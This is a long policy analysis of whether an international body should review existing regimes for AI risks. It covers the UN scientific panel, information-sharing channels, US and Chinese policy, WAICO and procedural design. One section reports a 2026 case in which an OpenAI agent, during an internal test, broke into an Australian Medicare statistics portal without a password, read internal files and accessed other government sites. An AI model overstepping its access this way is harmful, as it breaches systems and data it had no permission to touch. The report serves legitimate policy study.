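Many supporters of the UN's work would rather build on the two existing bodies than add a third. Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation argues that the Panel and the Dialogue are most valuable when governments use them together. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) thought the two bodies stood out for their ambition and design, and considered the agreement on them a substantive step at a time when governments agree on little.

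There is a good practical case for patience. The Panel wrote its first report in about three months, with one meeting in person and more than sixty online, and calls it preliminary. Its first full report is due in 2027. The Panel has also said it is ready to take on new tasks from governments, so they could ask it to examine particular regimes without founding a new body.

Money is another reason. The General Assembly told Secretary-General António Guterres to support the Panel "within existing resources". In February a journalist asked him how an organisation that was running out of cash would do so, and he replied that he had no doubt there would be ways to fund it. The Panel's first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. A second body would probably have to approach some of the same donors and recruit from the same fairly small group of experts.

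This argument is convincing for the Panel's weaknesses that come from haste or inexperience, but time will not remove those that come from the resolution. An older and more respected Panel still could not recommend a rule or study military AI, and the organisations it wrote about could still ignore it. Governments could change this at the 2027 review, but they could also let the Panel lapse.

The Panel's planned brief on governance instruments will be an early test of whether another reviewer is needed. There will be much less need for one if the Panel identifies specific rules that fail to deal with AI and officials in those fields respond. The need will remain if the brief mainly sorts instruments into categories.

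### Independence from governments

Oweke's main concern, in an article published three weeks before the preliminary report, is whether the Panel can be both credible to scientists and useful to governments. The IPCC and its counterpart on biodiversity handle this by giving governments a formal role in choosing the questions, commenting on drafts and approving the summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. The process is slow, and approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more political.

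The Panel works differently. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to be able to guide its administration and have more say in choosing experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed procedures, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution. He also doubts that the Panel can stay independent of industry, because four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology companies. After the February vote, Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

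In the Panel's defence, a report that governments had to approve line by line could be out of date before it appeared. No government could delete an uncomfortable finding from the preliminary report. Members have to keep disclosing conflicts of interest, and people who work at AI companies know things about the technology that outsiders don't. Four members out of forty cannot outvote the rest, although they could influence the drafting.

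This addresses the worry about speed better than the worry about usefulness. In the negotiations over the Atlantic seabird area, the reluctant governments found it hard to reject an assessment that their own experts had approved. The Panel's members don't represent governments, so a minister who dislikes a finding can say that nobody in the ministry agreed to it. A regime reviewer would need the cooperation of the officials who write the rules, and would probably have to give up some independence to get it.

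### Assumptions about the spread of AI

The other criticism is that the Panel treats the worldwide spread of AI as desirable, even though this spread depends on the companies whose power concerns it. McNeil (2026), who makes this argument in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, accepts that the Panel confronts that power more directly than earlier UN documents did, but argues that spreading AI requires the same companies' investment and expertise. A country might build its own data centre and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud software and OpenAI's models. A global AI fund, which the Panel says may help, could deepen this dependence if technology companies supplied much of the money or equipment.

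The Panel has a partial answer. It warns that countries may gain access to AI while losing control over its standards and safeguards, and says that the capacity to influence AI matters as well as access. It points out that a country can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without sending sensitive data abroad, and that the developer cannot later withdraw it. It also reports that AI has brought measurable health benefits mainly where clinics and follow-up care already existed, which gives little support to spreading AI everywhere as fast as possible. McNeil faults the Panel for not recommending a redistribution of control over computing power, but governments told it not to make such recommendations.

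But the Panel does not always keep to that restriction. It calls for "proactive investment" in neglected languages and says that shared financing for AI development may help. These are mild policy suggestions, but they favour more AI in more places. Governments made the same assumption when they founded the Dialogue, partly so that AI could contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals.

A body that reviewed existing regimes would find this kind of neutrality even harder. Its members would need a view of what a trade or labour rule should achieve before they could say that it fails to deal with AI, and governments often disagree about that. Poorer countries might see dependence on foreign AI companies as a failure of trade rules, while the countries where those companies are based might see it as the result of successful trade.

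## Would states and companies supply the information in time?

The UN's scientific panel works mainly from other people's published research. A body that reviewed the rules for banking, aviation or medicine would also need facts that AI companies and governments often keep private, while those facts still described the models in use. Outsiders usually get these facts only when a company decides to release them. In a well-documented case from 2026, an AI agent broke into a government website, and the government learned of it twelve weeks later.

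### What a reviewer would need to know

Suppose the body wanted to check whether bank security rules can cope with AI agents. Its staff would need to know three things, each held by different people: how well current models can break into computer systems, how often agents have done so in practice, and which banks rely on which models.

| Information | Main holders | What outsiders can usually see |
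|---|---|---|
| Test results | AI companies, and government institutes that test models before release | Whatever the company or institute publishes |
| Incidents | AI companies, through their logs, and victims who notice | Press reports and company announcements |
| Use by sector | Businesses that use AI, their regulators, and AI and cloud companies | Surveys and selected company statistics |

AI companies test their models many times during development, and they can't safely publish everything they find. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone else design one. Government institutes that test models before release usually promise to keep the details confidential. Open-weight models are an exception, because outsiders can test them and publish the results without the developer's permission. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, did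 this in September 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but nobody could do it with an unreleased OpenAI model.

Incidents are harder to see from outside. The victim of an intrusion may not notice it, and even a victim who does may not know which model was responsible or what task its user had given it. The AI company's logs contain both facts, but researchers without access to them depend heavily on press reports.

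Data on use is the most scattered. A bank knows which AI services it buys, but perhaps not which models its software suppliers rely on. The AI company may not know either if those suppliers reach its model through a cloud provider.

Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares making AI policy without verified measurements to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. The comparison fits test results well, but the more basic problem with incidents is that nobody may report them.

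### The present channels

In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code of conduct on advanced AI that the G7 countries had agreed in 2023 through their Hiroshima process. Companies answer a questionnaire on how they identify risks, test and protect their models, and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the answers. Most of the questions concern procedures, so a company can describe its process for handling incidents without saying which incidents it has handled.

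Government AI institutes have their own network for sharing information, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. China is not a member. The institutes have tested AI agents together and, in February 2026, published points of agreement on automated testing. But they mainly share methods, and no member has to pass on what a company told it in confidence.

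The most detailed public evidence usually comes from system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. Each company chooses most of the tests and decides how much to reveal. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety information about new frontier models and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within fifteen days. But the law defines those incidents narrowly, so an intrusion that injured nobody might not count.

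The European Union has the strongest powers. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models there have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents and test results. If a company withholds them or sends misleading ones, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents without undue delay.

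Even these powers would be of limited use to an international reviewer. The Commission has to protect trade secrets, so it could not simply forward what it received. The AI Act also largely exempts a company's research and testing before it puts a model on the market, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests.

| Channel | What companies or institutes supply | Binding? | Who receives it |
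|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Answers about procedures | No | The public |
| Network of AI institutes | Testing methods and some joint results | No | Member institutes, with some public reports |
| System cards | Test results and safeguards for one model | Partly, under state law | The public |
| EU information requests | Documents and test results | Yes, for models on the EU market | The European Commission |

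Companies therefore publish most of the public information voluntarily, and most of what they are required to supply is confidential. A new review body would start with only the public information unless governments or companies agreed to give it more.

Many governments have little information to pass on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 measures of preparedness, using public information up to the end of August. Only six had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Seven had such arrangements for warning other countries about risks, sharing cases or running joint exercises, although fourteen took part in international work on standards and evaluation. Public sources would miss a secret arrangement between two security agencies. The sample is also not representative, but thirteen of the 24 countries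 are high-income, so the world as a whole is probably less prepared.

### A breach on an Australian government website

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, then read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

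The Australian government has since released almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct what happened in enough detail to measure the delay at each stage. The dates below are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
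| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 97 |

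OpenAI recorded the incident almost two-thirds of the way through the 83 days. It found the incident while reviewing billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face hack. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review, which covered about 50 petabytes of data, and had told over a hundred organisations worldwide about incidents. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. A legal reporting deadline would not have made OpenAI find the incident sooner, because such deadlines normally start when a company learns of an incident.

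A deadline could have shortened the 29-day wait that followed. OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That explanation has some merit, because early accounts of an incident are often wrong or incomplete. In late September the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, knew of three other websites that the agents might have visited, and by early October OpenAI had confirmed access to data on at least five government sites in total. But the agency needed very few facts to take its portal offline. Kwon conceded at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". The company now promises to notify those affected immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*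 (2026).

The government then took nine days to inform its own AI Safety Institute. The officials who received the email worked on cybersecurity and treated the breach as a low-impact cybersecurity problem. They had not contacted the institute by the afternoon of 19 September, when someone in a minister's office asked about it and warned that people would want to know when the institute had been told. This is a small example of the problem a cross-cutting reviewer is supposed to solve. A report goes to the officials in charge of the system that an AI agent damaged, and they have no particular reason to tell anyone who studies AI.

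Governments can also want to keep an incident quiet. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. His caution was reasonable while his staff were still repairing the system, but a review body that asked governments for incident reports would often meet the same reluctance.

The Medicare breach did little harm, and OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny when it disclosed it, so 83 days is not a reliable average. The typical delay could well be longer, because an average leaves out incidents that companies never find. Reporting may improve, since the Australian government is considering a mandatory reporting scheme for AI-related cybersecurity incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI says it would welcome the mandatory scheme.

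### How fast the evidence ages

Whether a delay of this length matters depends on how quickly AI changes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need for the task. If that rate held, the length would grow over a delay of *t* months by this factor:

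growth = 2^(t / 4.7)

If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would double about 2.6 times during a twelve-month review, which is roughly sixfold growth. If the best models could complete a two-hour task when the review began, they could complete a task of about twelve hours by the time it was published.

| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
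|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's notice to Australia | 83 days | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| A one-year review | 12 months | 2.6 | 6 times |
| The Financial Stability Board's path from its second list of AI risks to detailed advice | 23 months | 4.9 | 30 times |

These figures are rough. In December 2025 the same institute had estimated a doubling time of about eight months, which would mean slightly less than threefold growth in a year. Models released after February exceeded even the 4.7-month trend, so the table may understate the recent pace. But the trend could slow down, and it rests on a limited set of tests in a single field. A sixfold increase in task length doesn't mean six times as much harm, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

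Some of a reviewer's findings would go out of date more slowly. A finding that current models cannot break into a well-defended bank might be true in January and false by the summer. But if aviation inspectors have no method for checking software whose reasoning they cannot follow, that will remain true until somebody develops one, however many new models appear. A yearly review could therefore still be useful for finding gaps in rules, but it would be much less useful for judging how urgent each gap was, and nearly useless as a warning of a new danger.

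### American policy

The most capable closed models come mainly from American companies, so a refusal to cooperate by the United States would hurt a reviewer most. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A month later the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel.

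This hostility is mainly toward political bodies, and American officials have been more willing to work with other countries on technical questions. CAISI belongs to the network of AI institutes and has agreements with American companies to test their models. A review body that looked like a technical network would probably be more likely to get American help than one that reported to the General Assembly. But it would also need to comment on other organisations' rules, which would make the resemblance hard to maintain.

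The US government has preferred voluntary promises at home. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a legally non-binding accord on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee in each company. Outside audits could produce the kind of evidence a reviewer needs, but foreign officials would benefit only if the companies or the government shared the results with them.

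American companies can also deal with other governments directly. OpenAI sent an executive to Sydney to apologise and answer questions from members of parliament, though no treaty required it to. It presumably did so because Australia is a valuable market and could regulate the company. A review body would have no market to offer and no power to regulate companies or summon anyone.

### China's new organisation

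China has responded to the UN's work by supporting it and creating its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Caixin Global (2026) describes as an independent body outside the UN system. Eight more countries joined soon after, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The 37 include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, but not the United States or any EU member.

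WAICO would be more powerful than a review body in that its Council can make decisions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the Council will try for consensus and can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. He points out a weakness in the founding agreement. It takes effect after only three ratifications, so two members would be enough for a quorum if no other country ratified it for a while.

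One of WAICO's stated purposes is to address AI risks collectively. But its functions, as Magliveras lists them, are mostly about development:

- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it;
- building skills and capacity;
- coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards;
- supporting joint research and open-source AI;
- promoting global AI governance and working with the UN and other organisations.

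None of these functions specifically involves collecting incident reports or testing models. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could add such work later. Until it does, foreign officials will learn little from WAICO about Chinese companies' unreleased models. Like the UN's panel, WAICO covers only civilian AI.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with fourteen other AI bodies and agreements. They scored each one by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the network of AI institutes −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. They concluded that no established body combined open membership, no test of a country's values and a focus on development. They scored WAICO from early announcements, because its agreement did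 not yet exist, but used finished legal texts for some other bodies. The agreement countries later signed still fits their description fairly well.

The two groups hardly overlap. Of the network's ten original members, only Kenya is also in WAICO. If each group shared test results only among its own members, neither would know much about the other's findings. A reviewer acceptable to both could be useful, but it would have to persuade each group to share information that might help a rival.

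There are some signs that Chinese experts want more exchange. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report has one co-lead from Renmin University of China and one from the University of Cambridge, and its contributors include staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. It recommends comparable safety tests, checks on companies' commitments, and incident reporting across borders. The contributors do not speak for the Chinese government, though, and those who recommend incident reporting may still be reluctant to report their own incidents.

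### The dialogue between the two governments

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Their statements, which appear side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange by November. China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place in November.

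On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said they were still establishing the incident channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in decisions on major military action. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. These are useful commitments, but they concern how governments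 use AI and do not give anyone a right to information about a company's models.

The rivalry has continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Beijing objected. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Officials who think this way will be careful what they reveal about testing, since rivals could learn a good deal about a model's strengths from a full account of its weaknesses. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

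The dialogue makes it more normal for the two governments to discuss AI incidents, which could help a review body, and they might later agree to share a summary with others. But if the channel works, each government will have a faster and more private source of information than any international body could offer, and less reason to support one. Countries outside the dialogue would gain nothing directly. A warning from Washington to Beijing would not have told Australia about its Medicare portal. António Guterres made the broader point at WAICO's launch that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, as quoted in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

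### Whether a review could start without both countries

Some people think no international review of AI could work without the United States and China. Companies in these two countries develop most of the leading systems and hold facts that nobody else has. The Medicare breach supports this view, because a wealthy country with its own AI institute and a large cybersecurity agency did not know that an AI agent had entered a government server until the developer told it.

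Relying on voluntary disclosure would also be unfair, because the reviewer would hear most about the companies that searched hardest for incidents and admitted to them. OpenAI might look more dangerous than a competitor that had never examined its logs. Some companies might respond by disclosing less the following year. If Chinese companies reported nothing, American officials could fairly complain that the body was studying only one side.

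Supporters of an early start can reply that much of the necessary evidence is already outside the two countries' control. The rules of aviation or banking are largely public, and the officials who apply them work in every country. Hospitals and banks see some of the harm themselves. Researchers can test open-weight models, including many of the best Chinese ones, without permission, and the EU can demand documents from American companies that want to do business there.

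They can also point to work already under way. An international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio has published broad assessments of AI safety since January 2025, drawing mostly on public research. The UK AI Security Institute's first trends report brought together evaluations of more than thirty advanced systems. The UN panel published its preliminary report despite American opposition. Finlay suggests connecting the panel with the network of AI institutes, which would give the panel better access to people who test models. But the United States belongs to the network and could object to sharing its work with a UN body it opposes.

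The case for starting early is convincing for a review of existing rules. Staff could compare how regulators in aviation, finance and medicine deal with models they cannot explain, and neither the US nor the Chinese government could easily stop them. The case is much weaker for new and severe dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first evidence will usually appear in a company's private tests, months before outsiders can use the model.

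If China did not take part, a reviewer could still test many Chinese models after release, but it would learn little about incidents or about models that companies kept closed. If the United States did not take part, the reviewer would depend on what American companies chose to publish and on what the EU was willing and legally able to share. A few of those companies might cooperate anyway, as OpenAI eventually did with Australia, but they would probably share more with a government that could regulate them than with a committee that could only write a report.

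## Can design make up for missing agenda power?

The founders of a review body cannot give it power over other organisations' rules, but they can write procedures that make its reports harder to ignore. Older organisations have tried several, including setting deadlines for replies and letting staff publish warnings without asking governments first. Each procedure also gives somebody a new reason to oppose the body.

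### A right to propose agenda items

The UN already holds this right at many of its specialised agencies, which are separate organisations with their own members and budgets. They include the International Labour Organization (ILO), the World Health Organization (WHO) and ICAO. The UN's Economic and Social Council negotiated an agreement with each of them in the 1940s. Under most of these agreements, each side must put items the other proposes on the agendas of its main bodies, after "such preliminary consultation as may be necessary", according to the UN's *Article 63*, a record of how the UN applied that part of its Charter.

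ICAO's members control their agenda in most other respects, but they accepted this clause, so the UN can raise AI there without a friendly government's help. WHO's *Rules of Procedure of the Health Assembly* repeat the commitment. The Executive Board, a smaller group of members that prepares the Assembly's work, "shall include" in the provisional agenda any item the UN proposes, once the heads of the two organisations have consulted.

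An early use of the right went well. In March 1947, after two trade union federations had complained of attacks on unions, the Economic and Social Council asked the ILO to put trade union rights on the agenda of that year's conference and to report back. The Council had the report by August, according to a United Nations paper. In July 1948, about sixteen months after the request, the ILO's members adopted a binding convention on freedom of association. *Trade Union Rights*, an archive entry, records that the Council then sent the ILO's decisions to the UN's Commission on Human Rights, which was drafting a human rights covenant. By the early 1950s the Council also had a procedure for complaints about violations, and a speaker in one United Nations debate proposed sending the ILO every new complaint about its members.

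The ILO was unusually willing to take up the Council's request, though. Its members had failed to agree on a similar convention in 1927, and trade unions vote there alongside governments. The request probably affected the timing more than the content. Even so, Belgium, the United States and Australia questioned whether the UN should urge governments to approve another organisation's work.

It is hard to tell how often the UN has used the right since. The next United Nations volume on the subject records no new developments in agenda proposals. But these volumes cover changes in legal practice, not every proposal, so the UN may have used the right more often than they suggest. No later case is as well known as the one from 1947.

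A place on a provisional agenda also doesn't guarantee a debate. In May 2013, WHO's Executive Board deleted an item on the health of LGBT people from its agenda and asked for consultations on the item's title and content. It promised to list the item next time without a title, according to *Evaluation annual report*, a commentary by the People's Health Movement, a campaign network. Time is short too. WHO (2019) expected 52 items and 20 draft resolutions or decisions at a single Board session, which lasts about a week.

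The right to propose agenda items has met resistance from the start. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) promised only "due consideration" of the UN's items, and a later United Nations volume shows that the International Finance Corporation, the Bank's arm for private business, got the same weak wording in 1957. On the UN side, the Economic and Social Council refused an item from UNESCO in 1949, even though the clause lets each body propose items to the other. When the UN's industrial development agency became a separate organisation in 1985, its draft agreement would have obliged the UN to put the agency's items before the General Assembly. The United Nations account of the negotiations shows that the final text names only the Economic and Social Council and makes access to other bodies subject to their rules. The International Criminal Court has a weaker right, because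 the Secretary-General only brings its proposed items to the attention of the UN body concerned, according to Law Insider's *Agenda Items*.

An AI review body's access would depend on its legal form. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, faced a similar choice for a new advisory centre, which could be a specialised agency, a related organisation or part of the General Assembly. As part of the UN, an AI body could ask the Economic and Social Council to use the existing right on its behalf. As a separate organisation, it would have to negotiate an agreement with every agency, and even one negotiation can be slow. The World Tourism Organization asked to become a specialised agency in December 2001, and its draft agreement with the UN is dated February 2003, according to the United Nations' *Relationship agreement with the World Tourism Organization* (2003).

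The easiest way for a review body to get agenda power is therefore to belong to the UN, which is also the arrangement the United States is most likely to oppose. That arrangement would still leave out finance and trade, because neither the Financial Stability Board (FSB) nor the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a UN specialised agency.

### A deadline for replies

The same UN agreements require most agencies to put formal UN recommendations before their members "as soon as possible" and to report "in due course" on what they did in response. Neither phrase sets a date, and the World Bank and IMF did not accept the duty to report.

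Aviation has a stricter rule. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a country that receives a safety recommendation from another country's air accident investigators must say within ninety days what it has done or is considering, or why it will do nothing.

The closest precedent for a body that reviews several organisations is the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, a small group of inspectors who examine how UN organisations are run. They can recommend changes but not order them. Under the unit's statute, the head of an organisation has three months to comment on a report about that organisation alone, or six months if the report covers several.

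Two of the inspectors, Abraszewski and Quijano (1993), reviewed the provisions on staff pay and conditions in the UN's agreements with its agencies. A United Nations catalogue entry dates the Secretary-General's note with their report to 10 September 1993, and a second United Nations note with the organisations' joint comments followed on 9 November. The organisations may have seen the report earlier, so they probably had more than two months to respond. They also knew the subject of staff pay well, which would make a prompt answer easier.

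A deadline does not help if nobody starts the procedure. Under the UN convention against racial discrimination, two governments in a dispute have three months to say whether they accept a conciliation commission's recommendations. Lehtimaki, Reidy and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Review and Investigation Mechanisms to Prevent Future Pandemics*, found that governments have rarely used such commissions. They also compared reviews in health, trade, human rights and other fields and found no penalty or reward tied directly to the review process.

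A deadline for replying is fairly easy to accept politically, since the recipient can still say no. But each organisation has to separately accept the duty to reply, and the World Bank and IMF have stayed outside the Joint Inspection Unit. The greater danger is that recipients reply politely without committing to anything. An AI body could reduce this danger by asking the recipient to accept the finding, reject it or name a date for a decision, and to give reasons in each case.

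### Members who also make the decisions

A review body can draw its members from the organisations it reviews. The FSB's senior membership is the most successful example, but the WTO went further in law. Its founding agreement requires the General Council itself to meet as the Trade Policy Review Body, so the same governments review a country's trade policy and make WTO decisions.

They accepted this partly because the agreement forbids using a review to enforce obligations or impose new commitments. Lehtimaki and colleagues report criticism that the reviews are too optimistic because WTO staff and other governments are under pressure to be positive. A government that criticises another may be reviewed itself the following year.

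The IMF's Executive Board discusses a yearly review of each member's economy and approves loans. A country that might need a loan has a reason to listen to the Board, though it has no legal duty to follow its advice. An AI review body would have no loans to offer.

Scholars disagree about how much shared membership achieves. Giesen and colleagues describe one view, based on research into EU committees, that such bodies are just smaller versions of the council they serve, where officials repeat their governments' positions. Giesen and colleagues are more hopeful, but only about committees that draft decisions, which a review body would not do.

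An AI review body would also face a practical problem, because hardly anyone sits on the governing bodies of aviation, health and finance at once. One solution is a small permanent group that adds different officials for each review. For a review of hospital software, for example, it would add health officials who attend WHO's Executive Board. Governments would probably like this, since their own officials would have a say in the findings. But the reviews would be less candid, and the permanent members would have to stop each one from becoming another meeting of health or aviation specialists.

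### Staff who can start a review

Staff who need permission from governments to begin a review will often start late or avoid awkward subjects. The Joint Inspection Unit's inspectors can choose their own subjects, but they mostly study management, which is rarely urgent.

WHO's powers over disease outbreaks are closer to what an AI body would need. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, WHO may act on information from unofficial sources and ask the government concerned to confirm it. If that government declines WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share the information with other countries. Governments agreed to this after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, which China had been slow to report.

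The Covid-19 pandemic showed how hard such powers are to use. WHO still depended on China for access and data, and many critics accused its leaders of being too deferential. In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave, citing WHO's handling of the pandemic and its lack of independence from political influence. A secretariat can thus lose support by being too cautious as well as too bold.

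Staff also need someone to report to, and an urgent report is much more useful if that body can meet quickly instead of waiting for its yearly meeting. WHO's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Board* allow any ten Board members to demand a session, which must take place within thirty days and may deal only with the questions that made it necessary. In some emergencies, the Director-General may also call a session after consulting the chair.

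Morse and colleagues tried to combine speed with political support in their proposal for the UN's scientific panel on AI. Expert working groups would approve urgent reports and immediately publish them as preliminary drafts. A council of forty governments would approve only the main annual report. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. The UN created the panel without such a council. Letting experts publish urgent reports on their own approval would suit a regime reviewer well, because a warning about a new danger can't wait for governments to approve it.

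### An end date and an outside evaluation

The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that can discuss internet policy but not decide it, began with something close to an end date. When governments agreed to create it in 2005, they asked the Secretary-General to examine "the desirability of the continuation of the Forum" within five years. They extended it for five years in 2010 and ten years in 2015, then made it permanent in December 2025.

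The limited term probably made the forum easier to accept, since some governments had wanted a body with more power over the internet and others had wanted none. But the first review was not a very searching test, because it relied heavily on consultations with the forum's participants, who had good reason to want the forum to continue.

An outside evaluation can be more demanding. In 2010, after critics found a false claim about melting Himalayan glaciers in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN Secretary-General and the panel's chair asked an association of science academies to examine the panel's procedures. The academies reported in about five months. The panel then adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors, even though it had no end date. The academies did not assess whether the panel's reports changed policy, which would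 have been much harder to do.

WHO has at least asked about impact. Its list of papers for the Executive Board's session in early 2025 includes a report on the "functioning and impact" of its committee on health emergencies. The title doesn't show whether anyone outside the organisation took part.

An end date may put off good candidates, who may not want a job that could disappear in five years. Opponents can also withhold cooperation and then call the body a failure. If renewal needs consensus, a single government can close the body; a majority vote would prevent that. The United States might find a temporary body easier to tolerate, but it could also wait for the term to run out.

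### One finding, followed twice

Suppose tests show that AI systems can find serious flaws in common software within hours. Some of that software runs in banks, hospitals and aircraft, where repairs take much longer. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to test an update, and an airline may need a regulator's approval before it changes safety-critical software.

Such flaws can last for years. In December 2021, researchers disclosed one in Log4j, a free software component used in products across many industries. A US government review board concluded the next summer that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer.

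A reviewer could show that the three fields share the problem and compare their repair times. It would have to leave out details of unrepaired flaws and give them only to the software makers. UN agencies already protect sensitive material in a similar way. The UN's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1957 Agreement Governing the Relationship* (1957), lets each side withhold information if sharing it would break a confidence.

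The finding would then have to fit the calendars of the organisations that received it:

- **WHO.** Staff circulate a draft agenda for the January Board meeting four weeks after the Board's May session. Proposals close twelve weeks later, in September, according to WHO's *Agendas*. The Health Assembly meets in May.
- **ICAO.** The Council usually meets three times a year. The next Assembly is in the autumn of 2028. ICAO says that a new standard takes about two years on average.
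- **FSB.** It has no comparable fixed timetable for new subjects. It took 23 months to get from its second list of AI risks to detailed advice.

The rest of the timetable rests on these assumptions:

1. The evidence is ready on 1 February 2027, and staff take three months to write the report, as the UN's scientific panel did with its first.
2. Without agenda power, the body needs a government to propose the item. A prompt sponsor meets the September deadline at WHO and raises the subject in ICAO's Council that autumn. A slow one misses both, waits a year at WHO and goes to ICAO's Assembly instead.
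3. With the first two devices, the body can use the UN's right to propose items at WHO and ICAO, and consultation takes a month. All three organisations have promised to answer within three months.
4. Members agree to act at the first meeting that can decide. This is generous.
5. ICAO and the FSB take their usual time to write the rule or advice.
6. Each organisation checks the results a year later.

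The figures are months from the date when the evidence was ready.

| Organisation and route | Report | Written answer | First discussion | Resolution, standard or advice | Check on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, prompt sponsor | 3 | Not required | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| WHO, slow sponsor | 3 | Not required | 24 | 28 | 40 |
| WHO, both devices | 3 | 6 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| ICAO, prompt sponsor | 3 | Not required | 9 | 33 | 45 |
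| ICAO, slow sponsor | 3 | Not required | 20 | 44 | 56 |
| ICAO, both devices | 3 | 6 | 9 | 33 | 45 |
| FSB, no devices | 3 | Not required | No fixed date | 26 | 38 |
| FSB, deadline only | 3 | 6 | No fixed date | 26 | 38 |

Agenda power gets an item discussed no sooner than a prompt sponsor would, because the meetings take place on the same dates either way. It saves about a year if the sponsor is slow. If no government is interested, the item is discussed only if the review body has agenda power. At WHO, a sponsor's item must also be selected by the Executive Board's officers. WHO's *Background Note for Officers of the Executive Board* lists their criteria, which include whether the subject is a global public-health issue.

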